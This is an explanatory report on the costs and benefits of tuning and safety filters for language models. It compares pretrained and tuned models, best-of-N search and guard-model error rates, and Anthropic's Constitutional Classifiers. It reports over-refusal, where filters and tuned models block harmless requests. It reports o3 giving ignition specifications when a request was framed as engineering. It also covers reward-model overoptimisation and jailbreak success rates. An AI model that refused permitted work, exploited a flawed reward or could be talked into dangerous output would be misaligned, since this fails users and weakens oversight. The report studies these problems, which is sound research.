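Several developers still publish pretrained weights. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested pretrained versions of Qwen3 with up to 14 billion parameters, Mistral Small with 24 billion and Llama 3.1 with 70 billion. Pretrained weights for Olmo 3 and Ministral 3 came out in late 2025.

The American company Arcee AI wrote in *Trinity Large*, its early 2026 announcement of a 400-billion-parameter model, that "most 'base' releases have some instruction data baked in". Arcee published an ordinary Base version trained on 17 trillion tokens and an earlier checkpoint, TrueBase, trained on 10 trillion tokens with no instruction data. A researcher who chooses TrueBase avoids instruction data but gives up the last 7 trillion tokens of training.

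Other developers keep their pretrained models private. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* notes that Microsoft withheld the pretrained Phi-4 over safety concerns. Zhao and colleagues could test the pretrained GPT-4 only because OpenAI gave them access through a program for researchers. Outside developers usually can't build a design around the frozen pretrained version of a commercial model like GPT-4.

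### Suitable and unsuitable uses

An untuned model is most useful to people who don't need an assistant. Arcee AI recommends TrueBase for research and as a starting point for further fine-tuning. Untuned models also suit continuing a given text and tasks that need a realistic spread of answers. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), the pretrained Qwen2.5 put about 20% of its probability on the wrong answers when sampling from a target distribution. That share rose to 52% as the researchers added more of the weight changes from instruction tuning.

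An untuned model can also work for short factual questions and narrow tasks with a fixed output, provided the developer supplies examples, limits the length and tests the tuned version too. It is a poor choice for a public assistant, which has to handle follow-up questions, exact instructions and hostile users, and a worse choice for an agent that must use tools over many steps. A developer who wants a frozen design for those jobs will nearly always have to freeze a tuned model and accept the losses from tuning.

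## What does preference training supply that a safety filter does not?

A safety filter can block a harmful answer, but it can't improve an unhelpful one. Suppose someone asks a pretrained model how long to boil an egg and gets an article about pans. The article is harmless, so even a perfect safety filter lets it through. Tuning changes what the model writes, which is most of what a developer gives up by freezing a pretrained model.

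### InstructGPT's gains and losses

The best-known measurement of this gain comes from the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Contractors compared pairs of answers to requests that OpenAI's customers had submitted. They preferred a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to the pretrained GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred the tuned one 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. To find that prompt, two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for good ones, and the team used the one that earned the highest reward score.

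New contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences, which suggests that the model had not just learned the tastes of those contractors who had. The results also hardly changed on requests that customers had written for GPT-3, even though many of the other requests came from people already using early versions of InstructGPT and could have favoured it. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* announced in January 2022 that the InstructGPT models were now the default on the company's API.

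These same models got worse at reading comprehension and translation. Both results can be true because the benchmarks covered only a small part of what customers used the models for. Ouyang and colleagues classed about 18% of requests as classification and question answering, and about 57% as open-ended writing and brainstorming. If tuning lowered quality by 5 points on the first group, raised it by 30 on the second and didn't change the rest, the average request would improve by about 16 points, but a customer who only needed question answering would be worse off.

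### What each stage of tuning adds

RLHF added a good deal beyond what a developer would get by stopping after instruction tuning. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors preferred the final model to one that had only had instruction tuning about 73% of the time. The results of instruction tuning also depended heavily on the data. GPT-3 tuned on either of two public collections, FLAN and T0, won only 27% to 30% of comparisons against the version tuned on contractors' answers.

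*Don't Throw Away Your Pretrained Model* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives scores for three stages of Tulu 3, a more recent model that the Allen Institute built on the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B. Higher is better in every row.

| Test | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned | After preference training and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (Alpaca) | 14.5 | 52.4 | 57.5 |
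| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 27.2 | 37.2 | 56.8 |
| Writing poems | 24.6 | 49.5 | 77.7 |
| Obscure facts (PopQA) | 15.3 | 26.1 | 31.2 |
| Safety (CoCoNot) | 11.9 | 64.0 | 53.1 |
| Handling uncertainty (AbstainQA) | 62.9 | 49.4 | 44.4 |
| Variety of film reviews | 13.8 | 3.8 | 0.9 |

Instruction tuning produced 38 of the 43 points gained on following instructions, and all of the safety gain. Later training reduced safety by 11 points but produced about half of the improvement in poems and two-thirds of that in mathematics. The mathematics gain may have little to do with people's preferences, since the last column also includes reinforcement learning. Variety and the handling of uncertainty got worse at both stages.

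The pretrained model scored low partly because it had trouble with the question format. Its 5.1% on MMLU-Pro is below chance for a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question. This trouble may also explain why recall on PopQA rose with tuning here, whereas *The Alignment Paradox* found that tuned models recalled fewer obscure facts.

Work on Olmo 3 also suggests that the preference stage adds less than instruction tuning on some measures. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) compared the 7-billion-parameter model's public checkpoints on factual writing. DPO increased the number of claims supported by evidence, but also the number of refusals. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards then raised the share of claims that were supported. However, supervised training alone, on answers rewritten to match what the model already knew, gave a higher share than any of the public checkpoints.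 *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) tested how Olmo 3 models choose between gambles and found no systematic change from either DPO or the reinforcement learning that followed. It suggests that the differences between the versions came mainly from supervised training.

Preference training clearly affects how much people like a model's answers, but its effect on what the model can do is less certain. Better supervised training data can sometimes have the same effect.

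### The case for a negative tax

If tuning makes a model this much more useful, the alignment tax might usually be negative. AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, argued this in *The case for a negative alignment tax*. It points out that GPT-4 is far more useful and far better aligned than its pretrained version. It adds that every major laboratory has adopted RLHF, even some that seem to care little about alignment, presumably because they would fall behind without it. Anthropic's 2022 finding that RLHF helped large models also supports this view.

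This argument compares GPT-4 with its pretrained version, but RLHF usually rewards helpfulness and harmlessness together, so the gains it attributes to safety training may have come from helpfulness training. A reader raised this objection in the first comment on the article, arguing that telling raters to prefer helpful answers and ignore harmlessness would probably not hurt capability and might improve it.

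It is easier to see with three versions of a model. Let $C_0$ be the capability of the pretrained model, $C_H$ its capability after tuning for helpfulness alone, and $C_{HS}$ its capability after tuning for helpfulness and safety. Then

$$C_0 - C_{HS} = (C_0 - C_H) + (C_H - C_{HS})$$

If the three scores are 40, 75 and 72, the whole pipeline has a tax of −32 points, but its safety part has a tax of +3. AE Studio's evidence concerns the tax of the whole pipeline. The safety-training experiments by Sun and colleagues are closer to measuring the tax of the safety part, because they started from models that were already helpful. In those experiments, ordinary safety training lowered the Qwen model's instruction-following score by 12 points.

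AE Studio replied that RLHF changes much more than whether a model refuses, and that the dispute is partly about definitions. That's fair, because if alignment means doing what the user intends, helpfulness training is alignment and its gains count. But the distinction between helpfulness and safety training still matters for frozen designs. Freezing the pretrained model gives up the 35 points from helpfulness training, so it is a much better tradeoff to freeze the helpful model and add a filter, which keeps those points and aims to provide safety while losing less than 3.

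### Reinforcement learning and stored knowledge

Training can also make a model more useful by helping it recall facts it already knows. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (Zhang, Kaniselvan et al., November 2025) compared eight pairs of models, each made up of an ordinary assistant and a version trained to reason at length. On questions about the meaning of medical codes, DeepSeek-V3 scored 54.1% and its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, scored 77.8%. Prompting both models to work down through the hierarchy of codes before answering shrank the gap from 23.7 points to 7.5. The assistant therefore already had most of the knowledge it seemed to lack, and a prompt could bring it out without changing the weights.

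The developers of these pairs may have changed other things too, so Zhang and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They collected questions that Qwen3-8B, a tuned model, had failed in all three attempts. They trained it on facts that apparently never appeared in pretraining data, then tested it on facts that appeared there often and involved different kinds of relation. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the test questions from 0% to 10.1%, while supervised training on the same facts raised it to 0.96%. The model would have answered a few of these questions correctly by luck on another attempt, but the low score after supervised training shows that luck explains very little of the gain.

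The gain came mainly from training on newly generated answers. When the model trained repeatedly on its own fresh correct answers, without the rest of the reinforcement learning algorithm, it reached 9.62%. When it trained on a fixed set of its own correct answers, it reached only 2.40%. This resembles Chen and colleagues' finding that fresh samples protect a model from forgetting.

This is good evidence that changing the weights can improve recall, but it mostly isn't evidence for preference training, because the reward was for correct answers rather than preferred ones. The model also still failed to recall nine in ten of the test facts.

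### Partial answers and safe completions

A simple filter can only pass or block an answer. If a nurse asks about overdoses, a tuned model can also describe the warning signs and treatment while leaving out details that would help someone cause an overdose, or it can ask what the information is for.

OpenAI trained GPT-5 to respond in this more flexible way. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) reports that the company's earlier models learned either to comply or to refuse depending on what the user seemed to intend, which made them sensitive to wording. The reasoning model o3 gave detailed electrical specifications for igniting a fireworks compound when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused when different wording made the purpose sound more suspicious. In response to the innocent-sounding request, GPT-5 withheld the specifications,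 pointed to the relevant safety standards and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers.

The training starts with examples of three responses: a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then scores each answer for helpfulness $h$ and safety $s$, both between 0 and 1, and multiplies them:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

A clearly dangerous answer gets no reward, however helpful it is. A blunt refusal with $h = 0.1$ and $s = 1$ gets a reward of 0.1, while a safe overview with $h = 0.6$ gets 0.6. But a somewhat risky answer with $h = 0.9$ and $s = 0.8$ would get 0.72, so the product doesn't always favour the safest answer.

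Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. One was trained to refuse unsafe requests and the other to give safe completions. Human reviewers compared the two models' answers to 2,000 requests on illicit topics. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's more helpful in 30%. However, an automated grader found that the safe-completion model gave slightly more unsafe answers to openly malicious requests on illicit topics. Yuan and colleagues believe most of these were of low severity.

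Both versions had safety trained into their weights, so the experiment didn't test a filter. But a blocked answer helps the user about as little as a blunt refusal, which gets the lowest helpfulness score on OpenAI's scale. The experiment therefore gives some idea of how much help a blocking filter withholds on the requests it flags. It doesn't cover the much larger number of requests the filter lets through.

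An external component can do more than block answers. Aligner, the correcting model described earlier, rewrites them, and *ALTSTEER* (2026) uses activation steering to add explanations and constructive alternatives to refusals without changing the decision to refuse. Both still need a model that can write the better answer, either the frozen model or the one that corrects it.

### Picking the best of several answers

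Best-of-$N$ sampling, which returns whichever of $N$ answers a reward model scores highest, tries to add helpfulness from outside, but it can only choose from what the frozen model writes. More samples improve the odds of finding a good answer but also give the system more chances to pick one that the reward model overrates. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are good, 69% are poor, and 1% are bad answers that the reward model scores above everything else. Best-of-$N$ returns a good answer if the set has at least one good answer and none of the overrated ones, which happens with probability

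$$0.99^N - 0.69^N$$

This is 30% for one sample and 88% for ten, but it falls to 37% for a hundred and almost zero for a thousand, while the average reward keeps rising.

Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. They prove that, for best-of-$N$ and several similar methods, true quality either moves in one direction as selection gets stronger or changes direction once. If it rises and then falls, a single setting is best.

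They also tested this on 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. The frozen model was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia that had been through instruction tuning but no preference training. A larger reward model's scores served as the measure of true quality, and small reward models with 44 million parameters were trained to imitate its preferences, in some runs with a quarter of the labels wrong. In several runs, true quality rose with the number of samples and then declined. Their remedy, HedgeTune, finds the point where the decline begins, but it needs a sample of answers with trustworthy scores. Where a small reward model consistently disagreed with the larger one, it was best to ignore the small model and use the frozen model's answers without selecting among them.

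Frozen designs have no special protection against exploiting a faulty reward model, which RLHF can also do. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) notes that most search methods assume access to the exact reward, and that earlier analyses of best-of-$N$ offer no guarantee about real performance when the reward model is wrong. A filter that only blocks avoids this particular problem because it doesn't search for the highest-scoring answer.

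Generating many answers is also expensive. Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, reduce the expense by letting a small model draft several versions of each reasoning step. Their system adjusts the reward of each draft according to how much more likely the large model was to write it than the small one:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi_{\text{large}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{small}}(y \mid x)}$$

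In this formula, a larger $\beta$ gives the reward more weight. The system picks a draft at random, favoring those with higher scores. If the chosen draft's score is too low, the large model writes the step instead. Compared with sampling everything from the large model, this cut total time by up to 28%, usually with slightly lower accuracy.

Geuter and colleagues prove that the method approaches the ideal distribution as the number of drafts grows. With their settings, $\beta = 20$ and rewards of up to 1, even a loose version of the guarantee needs more than $10^{17}$ drafts, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof. The experiments show that search can use less compute, but they tested only tuned versions of Qwen on mathematics and science, so they don't show that search can turn a pretrained model into a helpful assistant.

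### Borrowing helpfulness from a small tuned model

Ding, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *W2S-AlignTree*, come closer to testing that, because they included pretrained models. Like proxy-tuning, their method compares a small tuned model with its untuned version. The score for a partial answer $y'$ is

$$V(x,y') = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{small, tuned}}(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{small, untuned}}(y' \mid x)}$$

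which is high if tuning made that text more likely. The large frozen model proposes several ways to continue, the small pair scores them, and the system extends the promising branches while occasionally trying others. This is Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from game-playing programs. At the end, the system returns the complete answer with the best score.

The instruction-following test used Llama 3.2 1B with and without tuning as the small pair. A separate reward model scored the answers, and higher is better. The last column shows the version that the developers had tuned further, without any search.

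| Frozen model | State | Alone | Best-of-$N$ | Tree search | Further tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Pretrained | −0.75 | −1.22 | −0.50 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 8B | Pretrained | −0.68 | −1.28 | −0.10 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Pretrained | 0.90 | 0.91 | 1.33 | 1.45 |
| Tulu 2 7B | Instruction-tuned | −0.13 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.52 |

Search improved all four models but left the pretrained Llama models far behind their tuned versions. Even with search, they scored lower than the tuned 1-billion-parameter guide did alone (0.64). Best-of-$N$ made both pretrained Llama models worse than no selection, perhaps because the small pair misjudged answers of that quality. The pretrained Qwen came much closer to its tuned version, which fits the earlier evidence that Qwen's developers include instructions before the official tuning stage.

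With search, a Tulu 2 model that had instruction tuning but no preference training beat the version that its developers had trained further with DPO. A second reward model gave the same ordering for all four models. No people judged these answers, and the comparison covers only one DPO model, but it suggests that search can replace preference training more easily than it can replace instruction tuning.

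Guidance from a small model is also unreliable. In *To Intervene or Not*, Gan, Li and Luo (2026) tested a simpler method in which a small tuned model supplies the next token whenever the frozen, unaligned model has low confidence. Across nine models and six tests, some pairs improved a lot and others got worse. When Qwen models guided larger Qwen models, results fell on every test. Pairs tended to do badly when the guide supplied more than about 20% of the tokens, but capping its share at 15% made the difficult pairs even worse. Gan and colleagues conclude that frequent intervention is a symptom of poor guidance, since the guide often does badly at the same points as the frozen model. Mixing the two models' probabilities according to their confidence worked better than always accepting the guide's token.

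A pretrained model can still be useful to a developer who also has a tuned one. In Feng and colleagues' method, three versions of Tulu 3 alternate in generating segments of about 50 tokens, and a small trained model selects which version generates the next one. The fully tuned version always generates the first and last segments. The combination scored 74.2 on AbstainQA, compared with 62.9 for the pretrained model alone and 44.4 for the fully tuned one. On TruthfulQA it scored 39.2, while none of the three scored above 31 alone. The method changes none of the three models' weights, but two of them had already been tuned.

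## How often do filters get it wrong in tests?

Freezing a helpful tuned model and adding a filter keeps the benefits of tuning, so any further loss of capability comes mainly from the filter's mistakes. In recent tests, filters flagged anywhere from none to more than 70% of harmless requests, depending on the filter and how alarming the requests looked.

### Two kinds of error and one threshold

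Most of the filters in these tests are guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to label text as safe or unsafe. A guard gives each request or answer a score $s$ and flags it if the score reaches a threshold $T$. It can make two kinds of error:

$$\text{FPR} = P(s \ge T \mid \text{harmless}), \qquad \text{FNR} = P(s < T \mid \text{harmful})$$

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless items that the filter flags, and the false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of harmful items that it misses.

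Moving the threshold lowers one error rate and raises the other. Suppose the scores of harmless and harmful requests form two bell curves of equal width, and the filter catches 95% of harmful requests with a false-positive rate of 1%. Lowering the threshold until the filter catches 99% raises the false-positive rate to 5%, while raising the threshold until the false-positive rate is 0.05% means the filter catches only 75%. Reducing both error rates at once requires a filter whose scores separate the two groups more widely.

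### When harmful requests are rare

Suppose 100 out of 1,000,000 requests are harmful. A filter that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest raises 95 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is right. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violent re-arrests, analyses this problem in general. If a share $\pi$ of requests is harmful and the filter catches a share $d$ of those, the share of alarms that are right is

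$$\frac{d\,\pi}{d\,\pi + \text{FPR}\,(1-\pi)}$$

For half of the alarms to be right, the detection rate $d$ must be $(1-\pi)/\pi$ times the false-positive rate. In this example the ratio is 9,999, so a filter that catches 95% would need a false-positive rate below 0.01%.

Developers can also place two filters in series. They can block whatever either filter flags, or they can have the second filter check only what the first one flagged and block what both flag. The last two rows of the table assume that each filter catches 95%, has a false-positive rate of 1%, and makes its mistakes independently of the other.

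| Arrangement | Harmful requests caught (of 100) | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filter, 1% false positives | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| One filter, 0.05% false positives | 95 | 500 | 16% |
| Two filters, block if either flags | almost 100 | 19,898 | 0.5% |
| Two filters, block only if both flag | 90 | 100 | 47% |

The second row requires a better filter, not just a higher threshold. The last row is too optimistic, because the second filter will often wrongly flag the same harmless questions as the first, such as a nurse's question about overdoses. If it repeated half of the first filter's false alarms, about 5,000 would remain and fewer than 2% of alarms would be correct.

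Systems that check both requests and answers usually block an exchange if either filter flags it. *PGuard* (2026) describes a family of filters that blocked 3.7% to 5.1% of harmless requests in ordinary text traffic and 2.3% to 2.8% of harmless answers. Used together, a request filter and an answer filter with these error rates would block roughly 4% to 8% of harmless exchanges, depending on how much their errors overlap.

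A much larger share of a filter's alarms are correct when harmful requests are common. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) estimates from earlier studies of user conversations that about 8% of real queries are malicious. At that rate, 89% of the alarms from the filter in the first row would be correct. The 8% rate may be realistic for a filter against every kind of misuse, but a filter against one rare danger would receive far fewer harmful requests.

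The share of alarms that are correct matters most to people who review alarms or suspend accounts. For ordinary users, the alignment tax depends on the false-positive rate. Someone who sends 20 harmless requests a day would trigger a false alarm about every five days at a false-positive rate of 1%, and about every hundred days at 0.05%.

### Eighteen guards on one benchmark

In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 guards released between 2023 and 2026. They took harmless prompts from real conversations and harmful ones from a collection covering nine kinds of risk. Four models answered the prompts, and the guards checked the prompts, the models' written reasoning and their final answers. Three other language models supplied the correct labels by majority vote.

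The main score was F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful items that are flagged).

| Text checked | Lowest F1 | Average F1 | Highest F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 39.9% | 75.8% | 91.2% |
| Reasoning | 24.3% | 66.3% | 84.3% |
| Final answers | 34.7% | 70.5% | 86.1% |

More than half of the prompts were harmful, so a filter that flagged every prompt would score about 70%. Five of the 18 filters scored lower than that.

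Even the best guards made many errors. PolyGuard-8B, which had the highest score on prompts, flagged 9.1% of harmless prompts and missed 9.6% of harmful ones. YuFeng-XGuard-8B did best on reasoning, where it flagged 15.8% of harmless text and missed 13.7% of harmful text, and on answers, where those rates were 14.8% and 10.6%. Other guards were less balanced. Google's ShieldGemma models had much higher false-positive rates than miss rates, and the reverse was true of Meta's Llama Guard 4 and the Allen Institute's WildGuard.

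The test's mix of prompts also makes precision look high: 92% of the prompts PolyGuard flagged were harmful. With the same error rates, that share would fall to 46% if 8% of requests were harmful, and to 0.1% if one in 10,000 were.

### Harmless requests that sound dangerous

Ordinary conversations contain few of the requests that are hardest to filter, so researchers have built tests that focus on them. XSTest mixes harmless prompts that contain alarming words with similar prompts that are harmful. PHTest collects prompts that only seem harmful, such as "how to kill a mosquito". In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) ran both tests on 13 guards, including their own LLaDA-Guard. The table shows eight guards' F1 scores on XSTest and their average F1 on six tests that mix harmful and harmless items.

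| Guard | Harmless PHTest prompts flagged | F1 on XSTest | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 27B | 2.0% | 41.2% | 35.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 5.2% | 88.4% | 78.1% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 6.8% | 83.4% | 75.8% |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 12.1% | 88.8% | 84.9% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B (strict mode) | 19.8% | 90.8% | 82.8% |
| WildGuard 7B | 23.0% | 94.6% | 84.8% |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 26.7% | 85.5% | 82.3% |
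| Granite Guardian 2B | 72.1% | 79.9% | 70.1% |

WildGuard had the best F1 on XSTest but still flagged almost a quarter of the harmless PHTest prompts. ShieldGemma 27B flagged very few of them, but its low F1 scores make it a poor filter at the threshold Lek and colleagues used. ShieldGemma's false-positive rate was low on PHTest but high on TRACE. TRACE tested smaller versions, but the difference is still a good reason not to rely on one benchmark.

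False-positive rates varied similarly widely in other comparisons. *PGuard* reports rates on requests, averaged across XSTest and OR-Bench (another test of over-refusal), from 6.1% for its best version to 22.4% for a competing filter. In *Exstill* (2026), a developer's comparison of its own guard with public ones, Llama Guard 4 flagged the fewest harmless prompts (6.8%), but its F1 in English was 13 to 15 points lower than that of the developer's guard. The developer's guard flagged 9.8% of harmless prompts, and the remaining guards flagged 17.8% to 29.2%.

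Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, tested two guards on 100 harmful requests, 100 difficult harmless ones and 100 ordinary harmless ones. WildGuard blocked all the harmful requests, but also 78 of the difficult harmless ones and 13 of the ordinary ones. Llama Guard 3 blocked only 10 of the difficult harmless requests and 1 of the ordinary ones, but missed 19 harmful ones. These counts are calculated from the differences reported in the paper.

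NotInject, another test, measures how false positives increase as harmless prompts contain more words typical of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for a model inside other text. Each prompt contains one, two or three such words. Lek and colleagues ran the test on eight guards.

| Guard | One trigger word | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 1.8% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
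| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0.9% | 3.5% |
| WildGuard | 0.9% | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0% | 0% | 2.7% |
| NemoGuard | 0% | 0% | 1.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.9% |
| ShieldGemma | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each group has only 113 prompts, so one extra false positive adds 0.9 percentage points to a guard's rate. A guard with no false positives could still have a true rate of up to about 2.6%. Only Granite Guardian shows a clear and steady rise.

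Some of these errors may be in the labels. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that many of its guard's apparent false positives were prompts that a filter could reasonably flag. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) found the reverse problem in a benchmark that labelled "Tell me a joke about men" harmful, so a guard that allowed it was counted as missing a harmful prompt. Both papers come from developers with an interest in excusing their own guard's mistakes, but the labels are open to real disagreement.

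Datasets differ in what they count as harmful. In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) trained the same guard design on different datasets. After training on ToxicChat, it had an F1 of 83.7% on ToxicChat's own test and 73.8% on WildGuardMix. After training on WildGuardMix, it scored 69.3% on ToxicChat and 88.9% on WildGuardMix. A developer whose policy differs from the training data can expect more errors than in the published tests.

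### Languages and dialects

An average can also hide groups of users whom a filter serves badly. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested three guard models and two older kinds of filter in 11 languages. The harmless test cases resemble hate speech, for example by quoting a hateful remark to condemn it. The harmful ones are hateful statements without slurs or swearing. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of harmless cases flagged and the second is the percentage of hateful cases missed.

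| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2 / 8.6 | 60.7 / 0.7 |
| Spanish | 30.5 / 9.3 | 63.5 / 4.3 |
| Mandarin | 23.0 / 24.3 | 61.2 / 5.7 |
| Arabic | 28.7 / 63.4 | 69.0 / 15.9 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9 / 77.1 | 56.7 / 40.0 |

Both guards are meant for judging requests to a language model, not for moderating hate speech, so the differences between languages are more informative than the rates themselves. Hindi had the lowest false-positive rate with both guards but also by far the most misses, so looking only at false positives would wrongly suggest that the filters served Hindi speakers best.

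Results for a language can also change with the test. Here, Qwen3Guard missed almost three times as much hate in Mandarin as in English, but on TRACE, 17 of the 18 guards had a higher F1 on Chinese prompts than on English ones.

*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports that its multilingual guard wrongly flagged 1,482 safe answers and missed 360 unsafe ones in a test of 29,053 answers in 17 languages. Only 16.6% of the answers were unsafe, so the guard flagged about 6% of the safe answers and missed about 7% of the unsafe ones. The paper describes the guard as over-flagging more than it misses, which is true of the number of errors but not of the error rates.

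Filters can also treat dialects of one language differently. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which toxicity classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested safety filters for image generators on five English dialects. One text filter blocked harmless prompts in Chicano English 28 percentage points more often than equivalent prompts in Standard American English. These were not guards for chat models, where the gap may be a different size. A developer would still need to test each dialect separately, because a low average false-positive rate could hide a gap between them.

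### Did the filter or the model refuse?

A filter on a tuned model gets credit for some refusals that the model would have made anyway. Zhang and colleagues separated the filter's refusals from the model's by counting the fixed message that the filter sends when it blocks a request. If the filter blocks $G$ requests and the model refuses $M$ of those that get through, the filter's share of the refusals is $G/(G+M)$.

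In tests of one guard in front of two models, with 100 harmful requests per test, the guard's share of all refusals was 0%, 41% to 45%, or 99%, depending on what it could read. The share was 0% when the guard's input did not contain the request, so every refusal came from the model. It was 41% to 45% when the guard read requests as a deployed system would receive them. The guard blocked 28 to 30 of these, and the model refused another 34 to 44. The share was 99% when the evaluation gave the guard a plainer version of each request than a real filter would have. The guard then blocked 98 requests, leaving only two for the model.

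To measure how much harm the guard prevents, a developer has to compare the system with and without the guard. The share doesn't measure this, because the guard acts first and blocks some requests that the model would have refused. In the realistic setting, adding the guard lowered the rate of harmful answers by 9 to 20 percentage points, for example from 57% to 48%.

A total refusal rate can therefore make an ineffective guard look good. In another of their tests, two guarded systems refused 100 and 91 of 100 harmful requests, but one guard had blocked 99 of them and the other none.

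### The same filter on a pretrained model

If a request filter misses a share $m$ of harmful requests and the model refuses a share $r$ of those, then $m(1-r)$ of all harmful requests reach a model that doesn't refuse. With a 10% miss rate, that is 0.5% for a tuned model that refuses 95% of them, but 7% for a pretrained model that refuses 30%. The filter's error rates are identical, but one system lets through 14 times as many harmful requests. (A pretrained model may still fail to give a useful answer to some of them.)

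Pretrained models usually refuse far fewer requests than tuned ones, but they do refuse some. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) found that pretrained Qwen, Llama and Ministral models all refused some harmful requests, and that the Qwen model had probably learned a good deal about refusing before any tuning. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), an ordinary pretrained model completed 44% of unsafe prompts written as text to continue, while one pretrained with safety measures completed 11%.

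Each stage of tuning can make a model refuse more often. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) tested Olmo 3 7B under conditions that pushed it to comply. The model refused or added a caution 46% of the time after instruction tuning, 79% after DPO and 87% after reinforcement learning. Results from testing a filter on the final model would therefore be a poor guide to how the same filter performs on an earlier version.

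False positives also matter more with a pretrained model. A tuned model already refuses some harmless requests, so a filter that blocks those same requests adds no over-refusal. If a filter flags 5% of harmless requests and the tuned model would have refused half of those, the filter adds 2.5 percentage points of over-refusal. With a pretrained model that refuses few harmless requests, it adds nearly 5 points.

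A filter that reads answers can have different error rates depending on which model wrote them. On TRACE, Llama Guard 2 had an F1 of 66.6% on answers from Qwen models and 58.1% on answers from Gemma models, though YuFeng-XGuard-8B's F1 differed by less than two points between the two groups. All four models that wrote the answers had been tuned, so the test doesn't cover the rambling text a pretrained model might produce.

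A filter depends most closely on the model when it reads the model's internal activations, as Apple's side-adapter classifier does. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set simple filters of this kind to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model without changing the filters. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons, and in the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The filters remained almost as good at ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones, so a developer who checked only the ranking would have missed the problem.

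Switching from the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B to its tuned version did not double or halve the false-positive rate, so a change that large isn't inevitable. In all nine comparisons of the study's first phase, Shire and Kim brought the rate back to its target by resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts.

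## What have filters cost in deployed systems?

Filters on live traffic flag a much smaller share of requests than guards do in published tests, partly because most users never ask about the subjects the filters cover. The cases Anthropic has reported for its Claude models range from a filter against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that blocked about one exchange in 2,000 to a model that, at launch, sent most biology questions to a weaker model.

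### Two generations of Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two filters, one for requests and one for answers. The company writes a "constitution" listing what is and isn't allowed (for example, it allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas). It then has Claude generate examples of both and trains the filters on them.

A prototype filter withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks but refused too many harmless requests to be practical. The next version cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. The refusal figure is uncertain because it reflects only about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, an increase that was not statistically significant.

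In January 2026 Anthropic introduced a successor. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on harmless queries and about 1% extra computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) give the technical details in *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

The saving comes from a cheap first check, a linear probe, which reuses the main model's activations, as Apple's side adapters do. If $\psi_t$ is the list of activations from all layers at token $t$, the probe's score is a weighted sum:

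$$z_t = w^{\top}\psi_t + b$$

The system averages this score over recent tokens, so one odd word doesn't trigger it. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token for an open model with 27 billion parameters. A separate filter with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion operations per token.

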